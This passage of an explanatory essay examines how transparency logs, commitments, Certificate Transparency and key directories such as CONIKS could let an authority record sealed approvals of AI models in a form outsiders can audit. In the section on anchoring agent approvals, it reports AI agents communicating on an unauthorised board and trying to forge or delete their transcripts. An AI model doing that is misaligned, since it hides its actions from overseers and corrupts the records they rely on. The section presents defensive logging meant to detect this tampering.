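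Even after logging a hash, the authority can keep the entry closed unless a court order or a rule with a penalty forces it to disclose the contents. About three weeks after Anthropic's ledger went online, Garrity counted ten entries still unopened past the company's 90-day deadline, although its policy allows extensions (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*).

### Four ways to cheat

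Binding prevents the authority from changing an entry's contents, but the authority still decides what to put there. It could commit to an empty list or a page of random characters, and the entry would look like any other. Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches what happened in the world, so somebody has to open entries and read them. An inspector who could demand the openings of 20 entries chosen at random from 200 would have about a two in three chance of catching an authority that had faked ten. Designs for sealed court orders require the authority to prove mathematically that it can open an entry, but it could also prove this for an entry containing random characters.

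An authority could cheat by logging two documents on the same day, a strict list and a lenient one. It would use the lenient list and, after an accident, reveal the strict one. To prevent this, each entry needs a public name and version number, such as "biology list, version 7", with only one current entry per name, a rule that the key directory CONIKS enforces. The authority should also have to reveal the documents behind replaced entries, at least to an inspector. On Anthropic's ledger, an edited report gets a new hash and a new entry, and the old entry stays in the list marked as withdrawn. If the company withdraws an entry before publishing the report, the entry shows only a hash and a date, so outsiders can count these withdrawals but can't tell whether the company fixed a typo or abandoned a version.

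The authority may also lose r, or claim to have lost it. It then cannot prove what the entry contains, even if it still has the document. Keeping copies of r guards against loss, but each copy could be stolen. The authority can instead divide r among several people using a method of Adi Shamir's, which Pedersen devised his commitment to improve. Suppose there are five people and any three should be able to recover a secret s. The authority chooses a curve, y = s + ax + bx², with random a and b, and gives each person one point on it. Three points determine the curve and therefore s, while two are consistent with every possible s. In Pedersen's version, the authority also publishes commitments to s, a and b so that each person can check that their point lies on the curve. The rules should also treat an entry the authority cannot open as a violation, because the authority may otherwise benefit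 from losing r.

Finally, the authority could log the strict list and have everyone work from the lenient one. The log would not reveal the switch, so the people and programs that use the document have to check their copies against it. The program that certifies a model could take the list and r as inputs, recompute the commitment, and stop if the result is not in the log. People who apply the document should each receive r with their copy. If the White House had logged its framework, every company in the programme could have confirmed that it had the same text as the others without disclosing any of it.

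Frankle and colleagues rely on a check like this for surveillance requests. A law enforcement agency might log one request for a user's data and send the company a different one, but the company would notice and could tell the judge. If the agency and the company conspire, Frankle and colleagues offer no technical remedy and leave the matter to the judge who later sees the evidence in court.

### A log that stores only signed checksums

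Sigsum is a transparency log designed to make every use of a signing key visible. The signer hashes a file, signs the hash (which Sigsum calls a checksum), and submits the hash and signature. The log never receives the file, which can be a program or, as Sigsum suggests, a text document. Entries can't contain free text, so nobody can plant illegal material in the permanent log.

In Sigsum, the signer gets back a proof that the checksum is in the log and sends it out with the file. The recipient's software verifies the proof without contacting the log. Monitors search the log for signatures made with particular keys. Independent witnesses sign the log's root after checking that the new version of the log extends the old one, and the recipient's software requires enough of their signatures. This makes it hard to show different versions of the log to different people. Sigsum is meant to withstand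 an attacker who controls the signer's key, the log itself and a few of the witnesses.

An AI licensing authority could use this design almost unchanged. If chips required a Sigsum proof, the authority would have to log every approval. It would also need to add a random value to each document before hashing it, because the checksum is an ordinary SHA-256 hash and someone could otherwise use it to confirm a guess at the document's contents.

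Software logs are useful because monitors can spot a checksum that matches no published program, a sign that somebody may have signed a malicious version for a single victim. Monitors couldn't do this with a log of secret approvals, because none of the checksums would match anything public. They could count the approvals, but they couldn't tell a lenient approval for a favoured company from the rest.

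### Anchoring approvals of AI agents' actions

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes logging hashes of more routine approvals, such as an employee's permission for an AI agent to change a computer system. The paper responds to the July attack on Hugging Face. Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They also found attempts to forge, edit or delete the transcripts. Because agents may tamper with records they can access, those records are poor evidence of what the agents did.

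In the proposed system, software records an event in a standard format, hashes the record, and anchors the hash by placing it in a blockchain or another log outside the agents' environment. The records themselves stay in private storage. Important events, such as human approvals, may get their own entries immediately, while routine messages can be batched under a single Merkle root. In one of the paper's examples, an agent finds a faulty cloud setting, an analyst approves a repair, and a second agent carries it out. If somebody later questions whether the approval came first, an auditor can hash the stored records again and compare the hashes with the log.

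Brömme's sample record contains SHA-512 hashes with no random value added, and an approval can be easy to guess. If an attacker knows everything except the analyst's yes or no and the minute of the day, there are only 2,880 possibilities to test against the hash. The paper allows other kinds of commitment, and a salted one would solve this problem.

According to Brömme, a matching hash shows that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time, but not that it is true or that its author had the authority to approve anything. The order of entries in a blockchain may reflect network delays, so the system has to number events itself. Events the system never captures can't be checked later, and an attacker who controls the logging software can suppress a real exchange and anchor a harmless substitute. Requiring several keys to sign each entry would make this harder, but Brömme points out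 that all the keys may sit in the same compromised environment. The paper reports no tests of the design.

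## How Certificate Transparency exposes hostnames, and why redaction was dropped

Anyone can read every entry in a Certificate Transparency log, and website owners have found that the entries reveal more than they meant to publish. Some of them asked for redaction, which would leave part of each hostname out of the log. Browser makers and certification authorities debated the idea at length, and the standard does not include it. A sealed entry hides far more than a redacted one, so most of their arguments also apply to a log of secret approvals.

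### What the logs publish

A web certificate is a file of two or three kilobytes. It contains the site's public key, one or more hostnames (such as `shop.example.com`), a serial number, the start and end dates of its validity, and the name and signature of the certification authority. Few certificates name the organisation behind the site. When Ferry, Valadon and colleagues tried to identify the holders of nearly 5,000 certificates in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, they found an organisation's name in only 430.

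Browsers accept certificates from every certification authority they recognise, so a failure at any one authority can endanger any website. Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis (*Uninvited Guests*) trace Certificate Transparency logs to incidents such as one in 2011, when the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google domains and attackers used them against people in Iran.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority now sends the logs a precertificate, a draft with all the fields of the final version. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the entry, typically within 24 hours, according to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026). The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since April 2018 and shows an error page if they are missing. Safari has a similar rule.

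People still use the logs to detect serious attacks. *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (Markovic, October 2026) reported that attackers had taken over the domain records of three countries or territories and obtained certificates for several Google domains. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reported that the hijacks affected Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and that a search of the logs found 32 unauthorised certificates. This search was possible only because the logs contain readable hostnames.

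Once a hostname is in a log, it stays public permanently, because the operator cannot delete it undetected. Operators shut down whole logs after the certificates in them expire, but other people keep copies. Ferry and colleagues describe a project that stores retired logs, some from 2018, in the Internet Archive. crt.name's *passive subdomain index* draws on those copies and never deletes a name. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* covers 6.8 billion hostnames and goes back to 2013.

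### What people have learned from hostnames

Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, searched the hostnames of nearly every certificate known in May 2019. To find personal names, they looked for the 10,000 most common American surnames and 7,579 given names, then examined the sites with the most matches by hand. To find business relationships, they looked for the names of popular websites inside the hostnames of other sites. They found:

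- more than 130,000 usernames on seven sites, most of them on the web host Altervista, because the sites obtained a separate certificate for each user
- 5,861 email addresses in the hostnames of an IBM database service, 2,646 of them IBM's own
- over 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security product, including the retailer GameStop
- a Discovery television app for Samsung sets, which appeared in a hostname in October 2017, eight months before its release.

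The owners had chosen all of these names themselves and could have picked less revealing ones, but Roberts and Levin doubt that administrators know how public and permanent the logs are. The forum post *Public certificate hostnames* suggests that some do not. In it, seiji asked Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, to take down a file that exposed "hidden" login pages with long random names. Let's Encrypt replied that it already logged every hostname publicly, as Chrome requires.

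Competitors and journalists read the logs too. In spring 2024 people noticed a certificate for `search.chatgpt.com`, and Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI To Launch Search Engine* (2024) reported it on May 2, along with a rumour that the search engine would launch a week later. The rumoured date was wrong, but OpenAI announced a search product that July.

### Scans that follow a new entry

Attackers also use the logs to find targets. For *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) set up 11 subdomains with random 12-character names and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. Somebody looked up each name's internet address between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the log entry. Nine of the 11 sites received their first web connection within one to two hours. One visiting machine tried 30 ports,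 probably to find a way in.

Kondracki and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale, with 4,657 certificates over ten weeks. Every hostname had a random part, so practically all visitors must have found it through the logs. These visitors sent 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 addresses, and the researchers identified 105 malicious campaigns in this traffic. Less than 2% of the addresses also belonged to bots that scan the internet in the ordinary way, which suggests that logging a site attracts visitors who would not otherwise have found it.

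*Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (Bin Tanveer, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent measurement, based on traffic collected from July 2023 to April 2024. It covers the newer IPv6 addresses, which are so numerous that scanners need hints about where to look. In one address range that was already attracting scans, registering certificates raised traffic roughly tenfold. The range then received on average 224,000 more packets a day than the researchers' model predicted for an unadvertised range, though the effect shrank after about 40 days. Across the experiment, over 90% of packets were pings, which only test whether a machine responds, so most of this traffic was reconnaissance.

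### The arguments over redaction

Under the usual proposal, the log entry for `payroll.example.com` would read `(redacted).example.com`, and only the certificate would contain the full name. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* collects the arguments for and against redaction.

Demand for redaction came mainly from businesses. A company may use public certificates on servers behind its firewall, and a list of those servers' names helps an attacker map the network. Opponents replied that Chrome already let companies exempt chosen certificates from its logging requirement, and that attackers have other ways to discover hostnames. The second point is true but weak, because the other ways take more work, and the experiments with planted hostnames found many visitors who seem to rely on the logs.

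Manufacturers had commercial reasons as well. If every camera or car has its own certificate, competitors can estimate sales by counting them. Redaction would not prevent this, since it leaves the number of entries unchanged. It also would not hide a new product with its own domain, because the domain would stay readable. Mozilla gives the example of a company that gets all its certificates from an authority bearing the company's name. A certificate for the new product's domain would reveal the connection before the launch, even with every subdomain hidden.

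Opponents worried most about over-redaction. Companies might redact everything by default out of misplaced caution, and some certification authorities might do it for all their customers. Supporters answered that redaction would hide only a few words of each hostname, so outsiders could still detect nearly all breaches of the industry's rules. But outsiders had caught several authorities issuing certificates for names with spaces or other illegal characters, and redaction would have concealed those breaches. An outsider who saw `(redacted).example.com` also couldn't tell whether the certificate was a false one for the company's main website or a harmless one for a product in development. An authority that could seal approvals without consequence would probably also seal too many.

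Another objection was that redaction might leave domain owners without recourse. Suppose the owner of `example.com` finds a redacted entry for a certificate she never requested. She needs to see the full certificate, but the certification authority may be unable or unwilling to show it to her. Supporters proposed that every authority have a public procedure for such requests, in which the original applicant could object to disclosure. But if an objection could block disclosure, an attacker who had obtained the certificate could keep it hidden. If it could not, an impostor might trick the authority into revealing a legitimate company's hidden names. Supporters also pointed out that an owner needs recourse against an unredacted false certificate too, but in that case she at least knows which of her servers is at risk and can warn its users.

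Finally, redaction may not last. A web server sends its full certificate to every visitor, and logs accept valid certificates from anyone, so any visitor can permanently log the unredacted version. Mozilla notes that this had already happened to some redacted certificates. A secret specification would be less exposed because only a few people would hold it, but any of them could still leak it.

### How the standard ended up without redaction

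Drafts of the second version of the Certificate Transparency standard included redaction and a related mechanism for companies that run their own subordinate certification authority. Such an authority could issue certificates only for the company's domains, and the log would have recorded the authority's own certificate but none of those it issued. The standard's editors later removed both mechanisms. Symantec, then a major certification authority, had meanwhile run a log called Deneb that hid subdomains. In 2018, Scheitle and colleagues noted that people were still trying to standardise redaction.

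*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) attributes the removal of redaction to technical weaknesses in the proposals. Replacing part of a name with a wildcard was a security risk and could hide only the leftmost part. Hashing the hidden part would not have helped much, because subdomain names are easy to guess. Scheitle and colleagues found that the ten most common, such as `www` and `mail`, accounted for 99% of all uses.

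The second version came out in 2021 without redaction, and according to Ferry and colleagues, nobody adopted it. The logs still follow the principles of the 2013 original, which make every hostname public.

Site owners who want to hide a name now have two main options. One is a wildcard certificate for `*.example.com`, which covers every name one level down, so the log never shows `payroll`. But if several servers share the certificate's private key, a thief who steals it from one can impersonate them all. Ferry and colleagues took private keys that had leaked onto two software-sharing sites and matched them to logged certificates. Of the 2,622 leaked keys whose certificates were still valid in September 2025, 45% belonged to wildcard certificates. This doesn't prove that wildcard keys leak more often than others, but each leak can do more damage.

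A company can also run a private certification authority, whose certificates browsers accept without logging. But it then has to install that authority on every device, which is a lot of work and impractical for outside visitors. Eskandarian and colleagues add that anyone who broke into the authority might be able to eavesdrop on all the company's traffic.

### Logging a commitment to the subdomain

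Eskandarian and colleagues proposed a better form of redaction, in which the log stores the main domain in readable form next to a commitment to the subdomain. For `payroll.example.com` it works like this:

1. The owner picks a random value r, computes C = Commit(payroll, r), and sends the full name, C and r to the certification authority.
2. The authority checks C and sends the log only `example.com` and C.
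3. The log returns a signed timestamp that covers both.
4. The authority puts the full name, r and the timestamp into the finished certificate.
5. A visitor's browser recomputes C from the name and r, and checks that it matches the timestamp.

The binding property stops the certification authority from reusing the timestamp for a different subdomain, and the hiding property keeps readers of the log from confirming a guessed subdomain such as `payroll`.

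The main domain has to stay readable so that its owner can find the entries for it. Eskandarian and colleagues suggest that she, or a monitoring company working for her, count them. If she has 12 hidden subdomains and the log has 13 entries, somebody may have issued a false certificate. If she also keeps a list of her own commitments, she can tell which entry is false, but not which subdomain it is for. In a log of sealed approvals, no one is as obvious a choice to do the counting.

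The design improves on ordinary redaction but shares some of its limits. Any visitor still receives the full name and r, and can publish them. The design also cannot hide a new main domain, which Eskandarian and colleagues leave as an open problem.

The dates in the logs also reveal information. Roberts and Levin plotted the growth of the seven websites from the dates when each username first appeared, and they warned that timing might still leak information even if commitments hid the names. For example, Altervista's competitors could still count new entries under `altervista.org`. They could not directly tell a new user from a renewed certificate, but renewals come at fairly regular intervals, so they could estimate the number of renewals and subtract it.

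### What dates, counts, size and signers reveal

Any sealed entry has similar metadata. A date reveals most when an outsider can connect it with a public event, such as an accident or a product launch. APNIC's *Certifiably vulnerable* (2023) points out that even routine certificate renewal dates can help attackers judge whether anyone is maintaining a site, and therefore whether it is likely to have the latest security patches. The maximum lifetime of a certificate is due to fall to 47 days by March 2029, or about eight entries a year for each site. As more owners automate their renewals, the dates will probably reveal less about how carefully they maintain their sites.

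Counts reveal how busy an authority is. A sudden rise from 3 biology approvals a year to 30 would suggest that many companies had built models capable enough to need approval. Counts are also one of the few things outsiders can use to hold the authority to account, since an unexplained extra entry may be a secret favour.

The list's size is easier to hide, since salted hashes all have the same length. But if the authority stored an encrypted copy of the list in the log, a reader could estimate the number of items from the file's size. The authority could prevent this by padding every file to the same length.

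If the authority signs biology approvals with one key and hacking approvals with another, everyone can see which field an approval belongs to. Using a single key for all fields would hide this, but outsiders would no longer know which department to question, and anyone who stole the key could forge approvals in every field. Cryptographers have also designed ways to hide which member of a group signed something, such as which judge signed a sealed court order.

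### One approval in the week before a launch

Suppose the authority grants three sealed approvals a year and logs each one the same day. An entry appears on March 3, and on March 10 a company launches a new model. The company won't say whether the model is good enough at biology to have needed an approval. Before seeing the log, a rival thought there was a 20% chance that it was.

To keep the calculation simple, assume that a company which needs an approval always gets it in the week before launch, and that unrelated approvals fall at random through the year. If this model didn't need one, the chance that at least one of three unrelated approvals would land in that particular week is

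```
1 - (51/52)^3 = 5.7%
```

By Bayes' rule, the rival should now estimate the chance that the model needed an approval as

```
0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.057) = 82%
```

The rival has learned this without reading the specification. If no entry had appeared that week, the rival could have concluded that the model needed no approval. The same entry would reveal almost nothing in a busier log. With 150 unrelated approvals a year, there would be a 95% chance of at least one falling in that week anyway, so the entry would raise the rival's estimate only from 20% to 21%. An authority that issues few approvals has to hide the timing in some other way.

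The authority could batch its approvals by combining all those from a quarter in one Merkle tree and logging only the root at the end. Eskandarian and colleagues suggest something similar for certificates that last only a day or so, with one log entry for a large family of them. If the authority skips quarters without approvals, an entry still shows that there was at least one. But other approvals would produce an entry 58% of the time anyway, so the rival's estimate rises only to 30%.

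If chips insist on an inclusion proof, the company has to wait until the end of the quarter, up to three months, before it can run its model. The chips could instead accept a signed promise from the log, as browsers do. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* describes the danger that a log may issue a promise and never add the entry. On the web, the log normally has to add the entry within a day, and any visitor who has received the promise can expose a log that fails to. Here the log would have up to three months, and the only holder of the promise might be a favoured company with no wish to expose anyone.

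Batching also weakens the evidence that a specification wasn't changed after approval. If an accident happened five weeks after an approval, the authority could rewrite the specification before logging it. It could avoid suspicion of this by giving the commitment to independent witnesses on the day of the approval, for publication at the end of the quarter. Outsiders would then have to trust the witnesses until the batch appeared.

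Alternatively, the authority could add exactly one entry on the first of every month. If no approval were waiting, it would add a dummy entry containing a commitment to a blank document. Readers would see 12 identical-looking entries a year, and the rival's estimate would stay at 20%.

But the count would become useless, because a secret favour could replace a dummy. Dummies would also defeat the check that Eskandarian and colleagues propose for hidden subdomains, unless the owner knew how many to expect.

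Pedersen commitments offer a way to recover the total. Next to each entry, the authority could publish a second commitment, C = g^b h^r, in which b is 1 for a real approval and 0 for a dummy. Multiplying the 12 commitments together adds up the exponents, which gives a commitment to the total number of real approvals:

```
C1 × C2 × ... × C12 = g^(b1 + ... + b12) h^(r1 + ... + r12)
```

At the end of the year the authority publishes the two sums. If it reports three approvals, anyone can check that the product equals g^3 h^R, where R is the sum of the random values, without learning which months had real approvals. The authority also has to prove that each b is 0 or 1, because it could otherwise use −1 in a dummy to cancel out an extra approval. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing b. Chips would have to reject any approval whose b was not 1, so the authority could not pass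 off a real approval as a dummy.

The total is useful if outsiders can compare it with something. If companies must declare their approvals at the end of each year and together declare three, a total of four means that somebody didn't declare one. The comparison fails if some approvals are lawfully secret, such as one for an intelligence agency.

Monthly slots may also be too slow when the authority needs to add a newly discovered toxin to the list, and an extra mid-month entry would reveal that something urgent had happened. Weekly slots would reduce the wait to at most seven days and would need only 49 dummies a year, which a log could easily store.

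For an authority with so few approvals, weekly slots with a verified annual total seem the best compromise. Outsiders still would not know when approvals were made, so they could not notice one made suspiciously soon after an accident or a change of minister. An extra approval could also stay in force for most of a year before the total revealed it. Publishing the total every quarter would shorten that period, but it would give the rival at least as much information as the quarterly batches did.

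## How CONIKS hides the names in a directory anyone can check

Messaging services have a stronger reason than website owners to keep names out of a public log. An encrypted messaging service keeps a directory of its users' public keys. When Bob writes to Alice, his phone gets her key from the provider and encrypts the message with it. A dishonest provider could give him its own key instead, read the message, re-encrypt it with Alice's real key and pass it on. A hacker who broke into the key server could do the same, and a government could order the provider to do it. Users can compare keys by reading codes to each other, but this is tedious and error-prone.

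If the provider published every key in a log, Alice could spot a false one, but everyone could also see who uses the service. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a directory that avoids this. Alice's phone checks her entry with a short proof that does not reveal other users' names or keys. Bob can confirm that he received the same key that Alice's phone sees under her name, but this does not establish that the key belongs to her. Her phone can warn her about any key it did not create.

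### A tree with one place for each name

A Certificate Transparency log lists entries in order of arrival, so a false certificate could be anywhere in it. CONIKS uses a Merkle prefix tree, in which the name determines the position. A position is a string of bits, and each bit gives a turn on the way down from the root, 0 for left and 1 for right. Real positions have 256 bits. In this example they have three, with Alice at 010, Carol at 011 and Frank at 110:

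```
                 root
               /      \
             0          1
           /   \     Frank (110)
         00     01
       empty   /   \
            010     011
           Alice   Carol
```

Each branch goes only as deep as needed to separate the entries. Only Frank's position starts with 1, so his leaf sits there. Nobody's position starts with 00, so the provider puts an empty node there. Anyone checking a proof can compute that node's hash. Each leaf contains the user's complete position and a commitment to the name and key.

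When Bob looks up Alice, the provider opens her commitment and sends him three hashes: c for Carol's leaf, e for the empty node and f for Frank's leaf. Bob computes the hash of Alice's leaf, a, and checks that

```
H(H(e, H(a, c)), f) = root
```

The provider can also use the tree to prove that a name is absent. Suppose Bob asks about Grace, who has no account and whose position would be 101. The provider sends him Frank's leaf, with the commitment still closed, and the hash of node 0. Bob recomputes the root and sees that branch 1 ends in a leaf with position 110. If Grace had an entry, the branch would have split to hold both leaves. For a name at 001, the provider would show him the empty node at 00 instead.

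### Keeping everyone on the same version

The provider updates the tree at regular intervals called epochs, which might last an hour. At each update it signs the new root together with the hash of the previous signed root, so the signed roots form a chain.

To deceive Bob, the provider needs two trees, one with Alice's real key to show to Alice and one with a false key to show to Bob. Every later root depends on the earlier ones, so the two versions can never merge, and the provider has to keep Alice and Bob on separate ones forever. Two different signed roots for the same epoch prove that the provider cheated.

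Phones check for such a split by asking auditors which root they have seen. The provider's best strategy is to show each version to half of the auditors. If Alice and Bob each ask k auditors at random, the chance that neither notices is (1/4)^k, or about one in a thousand after five checks each. Even if half of the auditors help the provider by telling Alice and Bob what each expects to hear, five checks each still expose the split about 94% of the time.

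### What a proof about Alice reveals about her neighbours

Bob asked only about Alice, but he also learned that nobody's position starts with 00 and that somebody is at 011. When he asked about Grace, he received Frank's complete position. How much he can infer from this depends on how the provider computes positions.

Suppose each position is the hash of a name. Bob can hash any name himself, so he knows that names whose hashes start with 00 are not in the directory. Carol's hash is 011, so she may be a user. With three bits this is weak evidence, because one name in eight has that hash. But with 256 bits, Frank's position practically identifies him, since no other name is likely to have the same hash. Bob can hash likely names until one matches. If the names are ten-digit phone numbers, this takes less than a second on a gaming graphics card. Bob could also collect other people's positions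 by asking about many invented names, then identify those people in the same way.

The internet's domain name system had a similar problem. One of its security extensions let people list all the names in a domain by repeatedly asking for the next one. Engineers replaced the names with hashes, but Melara and colleagues point out that attackers could still find likely names by guessing.

Adding a random value, as in a commitment, would prevent guessing, but the provider could then choose several random values for Alice and give her several positions, with a different key at each. In *Rotatable Zero Knowledge Sets*, Chen, Dodis and colleagues give this as the reason ordinary commitments to names aren't enough. The provider needs a function that outsiders can't compute but that gives every name exactly one position.

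### Verifiable random functions

CONIKS hides the names with a verifiable random function (VRF). Only the holder of a secret key can compute it, and its outputs look random to everyone else. The key holder can prove that an output is correct, and each input has only one correct output.

One construction uses the same arithmetic as Pedersen commitments, with a public number g whose powers take exactly q different values modulo p. The provider chooses a secret k and publishes G = g^k. To find Alice's position, it converts her name into another number h of this kind, using a public hash function, and computes

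```
y = h^k
```

The position is the hash of y. To prove that y is correct without revealing k, the provider picks a random r and computes

```
s = Hash(name, y, g^r, h^r)
t = r - s × k   modulo q
```

It sends Bob y, s and t. Bob accepts y if

```
s = Hash(name, y, g^t × G^s, h^t × y^s)
```

This works because g^t × G^s = g^(r - sk) × g^(ks) = g^r, and in the same way h^t × y^s = h^r.

With the toy values p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2 again, and k = 7, the public key G is 2^7 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. If Alice's name converts to h = 3, then y is 3^7 = 2,187, which is 2 modulo 23. With r = 4, the provider hashes g^r = 16 and h^r = 12 together with the name and y. If the result is s = 5, then t = 4 - 7 × 5 = -31, which is 2 modulo 11. Bob computes 2^2 × 13^5 and 3^2 × 2^5, which are 16 and 12 modulo 23. These are the numbers the provider hashed, so he gets the same s and accepts y.

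The hash has to include y. The formula printed in the appendix to *CONIKS* omits it, which would let a dishonest provider fix s first and then solve for a false y that passes Bob's check. Alice could then have two positions after all. (The main text of the conference paper uses a slightly weaker type of function, and Melara and colleagues switched to VRFs in a later revision.)

With a VRF, Bob can still see Frank's position, but he can't connect it with a name. He can compute h for every name he can think of, but he can't compute h^k without the secret. He can only ask the provider about one name at a time, and the provider can limit how often he asks.

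The provider still knows every name. Anyone who steals k can test guessed names against any positions that have become visible. Chen and colleagues note that the theft does not make it easier to falsify the directory, because the root still fixes its contents. The provider can recover by moving every entry to a position computed with a new key, but auditors then need proof that it changed nothing else. Chen and colleagues designed a VRF that allows such a proof without revealing the names, though the work required is proportional to the size of the whole directory.

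### What remains visible, and what checking costs

Outsiders can estimate how many entries the tree contains from the length of the proofs. The provider can add dummy entries, so outsiders learn only an upper limit on the number of users.

The timing of updates is harder to hide, because each user's position in the CONIKS tree is permanent. Someone who has looked up both Alice and Carol knows that they are neighbours. If he keeps requesting proofs for Alice, he sees the hash c change whenever Carol changes her key, for example when she gets a new phone. The provider could prevent this by periodically moving everyone to new positions, but it would have to rebuild the tree each time.

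Melara and colleagues estimated the costs for a service with about four billion users, hourly epochs and 1% of users changing or adding keys each day:

| Task | Download |
|---|---|
| Looking up one key | 1.2 kB |
| Monitoring one's own entry for a day | 17.6 kB |
| Auditing a provider's signed roots for a day | 2.5 kB |

The CONIKS prototype server took 2.6 seconds to add 1,000 entries to a directory of 10 million. Proofs grow logarithmically with the size of the directory, as in an ordinary Merkle tree. In *SoK*, Malvai, Falzon and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 30 designs for directories of this general type and found none that improved on logarithmic time for either lookups or updates without making the other far slower.

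The larger burden is that Alice's phone must check her entry in every epoch. If it has been offline, it must check each epoch it missed, and until it does, she won't know about a false key. Shorter epochs would let new keys take effect sooner but would also require more checks, according to a lecture at Stanford University.

Alice may also be unable to prove that a key is false. People lose their phones, so by default the provider can replace a key without a signature from the old one. If it replaces hers without being asked, she will notice, but it can claim that she requested the change. She can choose a stricter setting that requires the old key's signature, but then she can no longer update her entry if she loses that key.

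### SEEMless gives each version a new position

*SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) removed the need to check every epoch. The provider applies the VRF to the name and a version number together, so "Alice, version 1" and "Alice, version 2" have unrelated positions. It never deletes an old version, and auditors check that each update only adds entries. When Alice's phone comes online, it can request her whole key history and compare it with its own records. Epochs can therefore be much shorter. In the experiments, new keys took effect in less than a minute, compared with the hour proposed for CONIKS.

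Carol's neighbours can also no longer follow her updates, because her next key goes to a different part of the tree. The IETF's draft standard for key directories likewise gives each new value a new version.

But the provider could now show Bob version 1 of Alice's key after she has moved to version 2. SEEMless prevents this with a second tree, which lists the outdated versions. Bob's phone asks for proof that the version it received is not in that tree. *OPTIKS* (Len, Chase and colleagues, 2024) drops the second tree. Instead, the provider proves that every version up to the current one is present and that the next one is absent. This halves the storage, but looking up someone who changes keys often takes longer.

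Keeping every old version takes a lot of space. *Parakeet* (Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues) estimates that SEEMless would need about 27 terabytes in its first year at a service the size of WhatsApp, assuming 10 million new or changed keys a day. An authority with a few hundred approvals would not have this problem.

### Defining exactly what may leak

Chase and colleagues also defined privacy more precisely. The designers specify what each operation may reveal in a leakage function. An update, for instance, might reveal that the provider added 12 entries. They must then show that a program called a simulator, given only this permitted information, could produce roots and proofs that nobody can in practice distinguish from real ones. If it can, the real proofs reveal nothing further, because anyone with the permitted information could have produced equally convincing ones.

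The simulator imitates the update by putting 12 meaningless commitments at random positions. VRF outputs look random and commitments hide their contents, so outsiders can't tell the simulated update from a real one. If someone later looks up one of those entries, the simulator receives the permitted answer and has to make the entry match it. To make this possible, the definition gives the simulator control over the setup that a real provider doesn't have.

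According to Len and colleagues, a lookup in SEEMless reveals the current key, its version number and the epoch in which the provider added it. Chen and colleagues describe a subtler leak in updates. If Bob asks about Grace before she joins, the absence proof tells him what her position would be. If he is also an auditor, he will recognise that position when it appears among the new entries.

An authority could use the same method for its log by publishing a list of the metadata it is willing to reveal and proving that the log reveals nothing else. Outsiders could still draw conclusions from the permitted metadata. The rival who connected a sealed approval with a product launch needed only the approval's date and the usual number of approvals.

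### Sealed approvals under a hidden case number

For the biology model, the authority could use a case number instead of a username. It would apply the VRF to "case 4711, version 1" and store a commitment to the safety specification at the resulting position. CONIKS puts the name and the key in a single commitment, which the provider opens for anyone who asks. The authority would need separate commitments for the case number and the specification, so that it could open the first without opening the second.

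Someone who knew the case number could then confirm that an approval existed, when the authority logged it and whether a later version had replaced it. If she also had a copy of the specification and its random value, she could check them against the second commitment.

This arrangement makes it harder to log both a strict list and a lenient one for the same model, because "case 4711, version 1" has only one position. The authority could log the lenient list as version 2, but then anyone who knew the case number could find it. If chips also required proof that version 3 was absent, the authority couldn't leave some of them on an older version.

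The authority could still log the lenient list under another case number, so it should not choose the numbers. A chip could derive the number from the hash of the model file, but even a trivial change to the file would produce a new number. An independent registrar who assigned one number to each product would be safer, although someone would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product.

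Requesters who receive a Vaughn index can't tell whether the agency has left a record out. Absence proofs would help with this problem. After an accident, a judge could ask for case 4711 and receive either the entry or a proof that the log had no such entry. That proof would not show that the authority had never signed anything for the model, unless chips refused to run models whose approvals were missing from the log.

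The authority could also decline to answer. Servers sometimes fail, so a missing answer doesn't prove misconduct, and the rules would have to specify who is entitled to an answer and how soon. Melara and colleagues suggest that users whose provider ignores them send their requests through other providers. Independent witnesses could likewise forward questions to the authority and testify if it didn't answer.

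All of these checks require the case number. The VRF protects the number from people who see only the log and its proofs, but not from people who can ask the authority about case numbers. If the authority numbered its cases from 1 to 200 and answered everyone, 200 questions would reveal which cases had approvals. The authority could use long random case numbers instead, but then only people who had been given a number could ask about it.

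The company would know its own number, and the chips that run its model would also hold it. A judge or inspector should get it from the company or the registrar, because the authority could supply the number of a different case. The public would know it only if somebody published it.

For commercial models, the best rule would probably be to print the case number in the product's documentation, as manufacturers do with the licence numbers of medicines. Competitors would learn that the model had needed an approval, but that would not help anyone make a toxin. Customers and journalists could then check that the approval existed and notice if the authority replaced it. An intelligence agency's model would need a secret number, so only people the government had chosen to tell could check its approval.

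## Key directories in WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal, and their reliance on owners

WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal run key directories that build on ideas from CONIKS. Auditors can check these directories without seeing any names or keys, which makes them the nearest working example of a log of secret approvals. But auditors catch only some kinds of cheating, so the services rely on each user's phone to recognise a false key. Nobody is in quite the same position to check a secret approval.

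### WhatsApp

When someone installs WhatsApp, the phone creates a key pair and sends the public key to the server, which puts a copy in a queue. WhatsApp's *Key Transparency Overview* (2023) describes a program that empties the queue every five minutes, adds the new keys to a Merkle prefix tree and signs the new root. The program computes each entry's position by applying a VRF to the phone number, the key's version number and a marker for whether that version is current or outdated.

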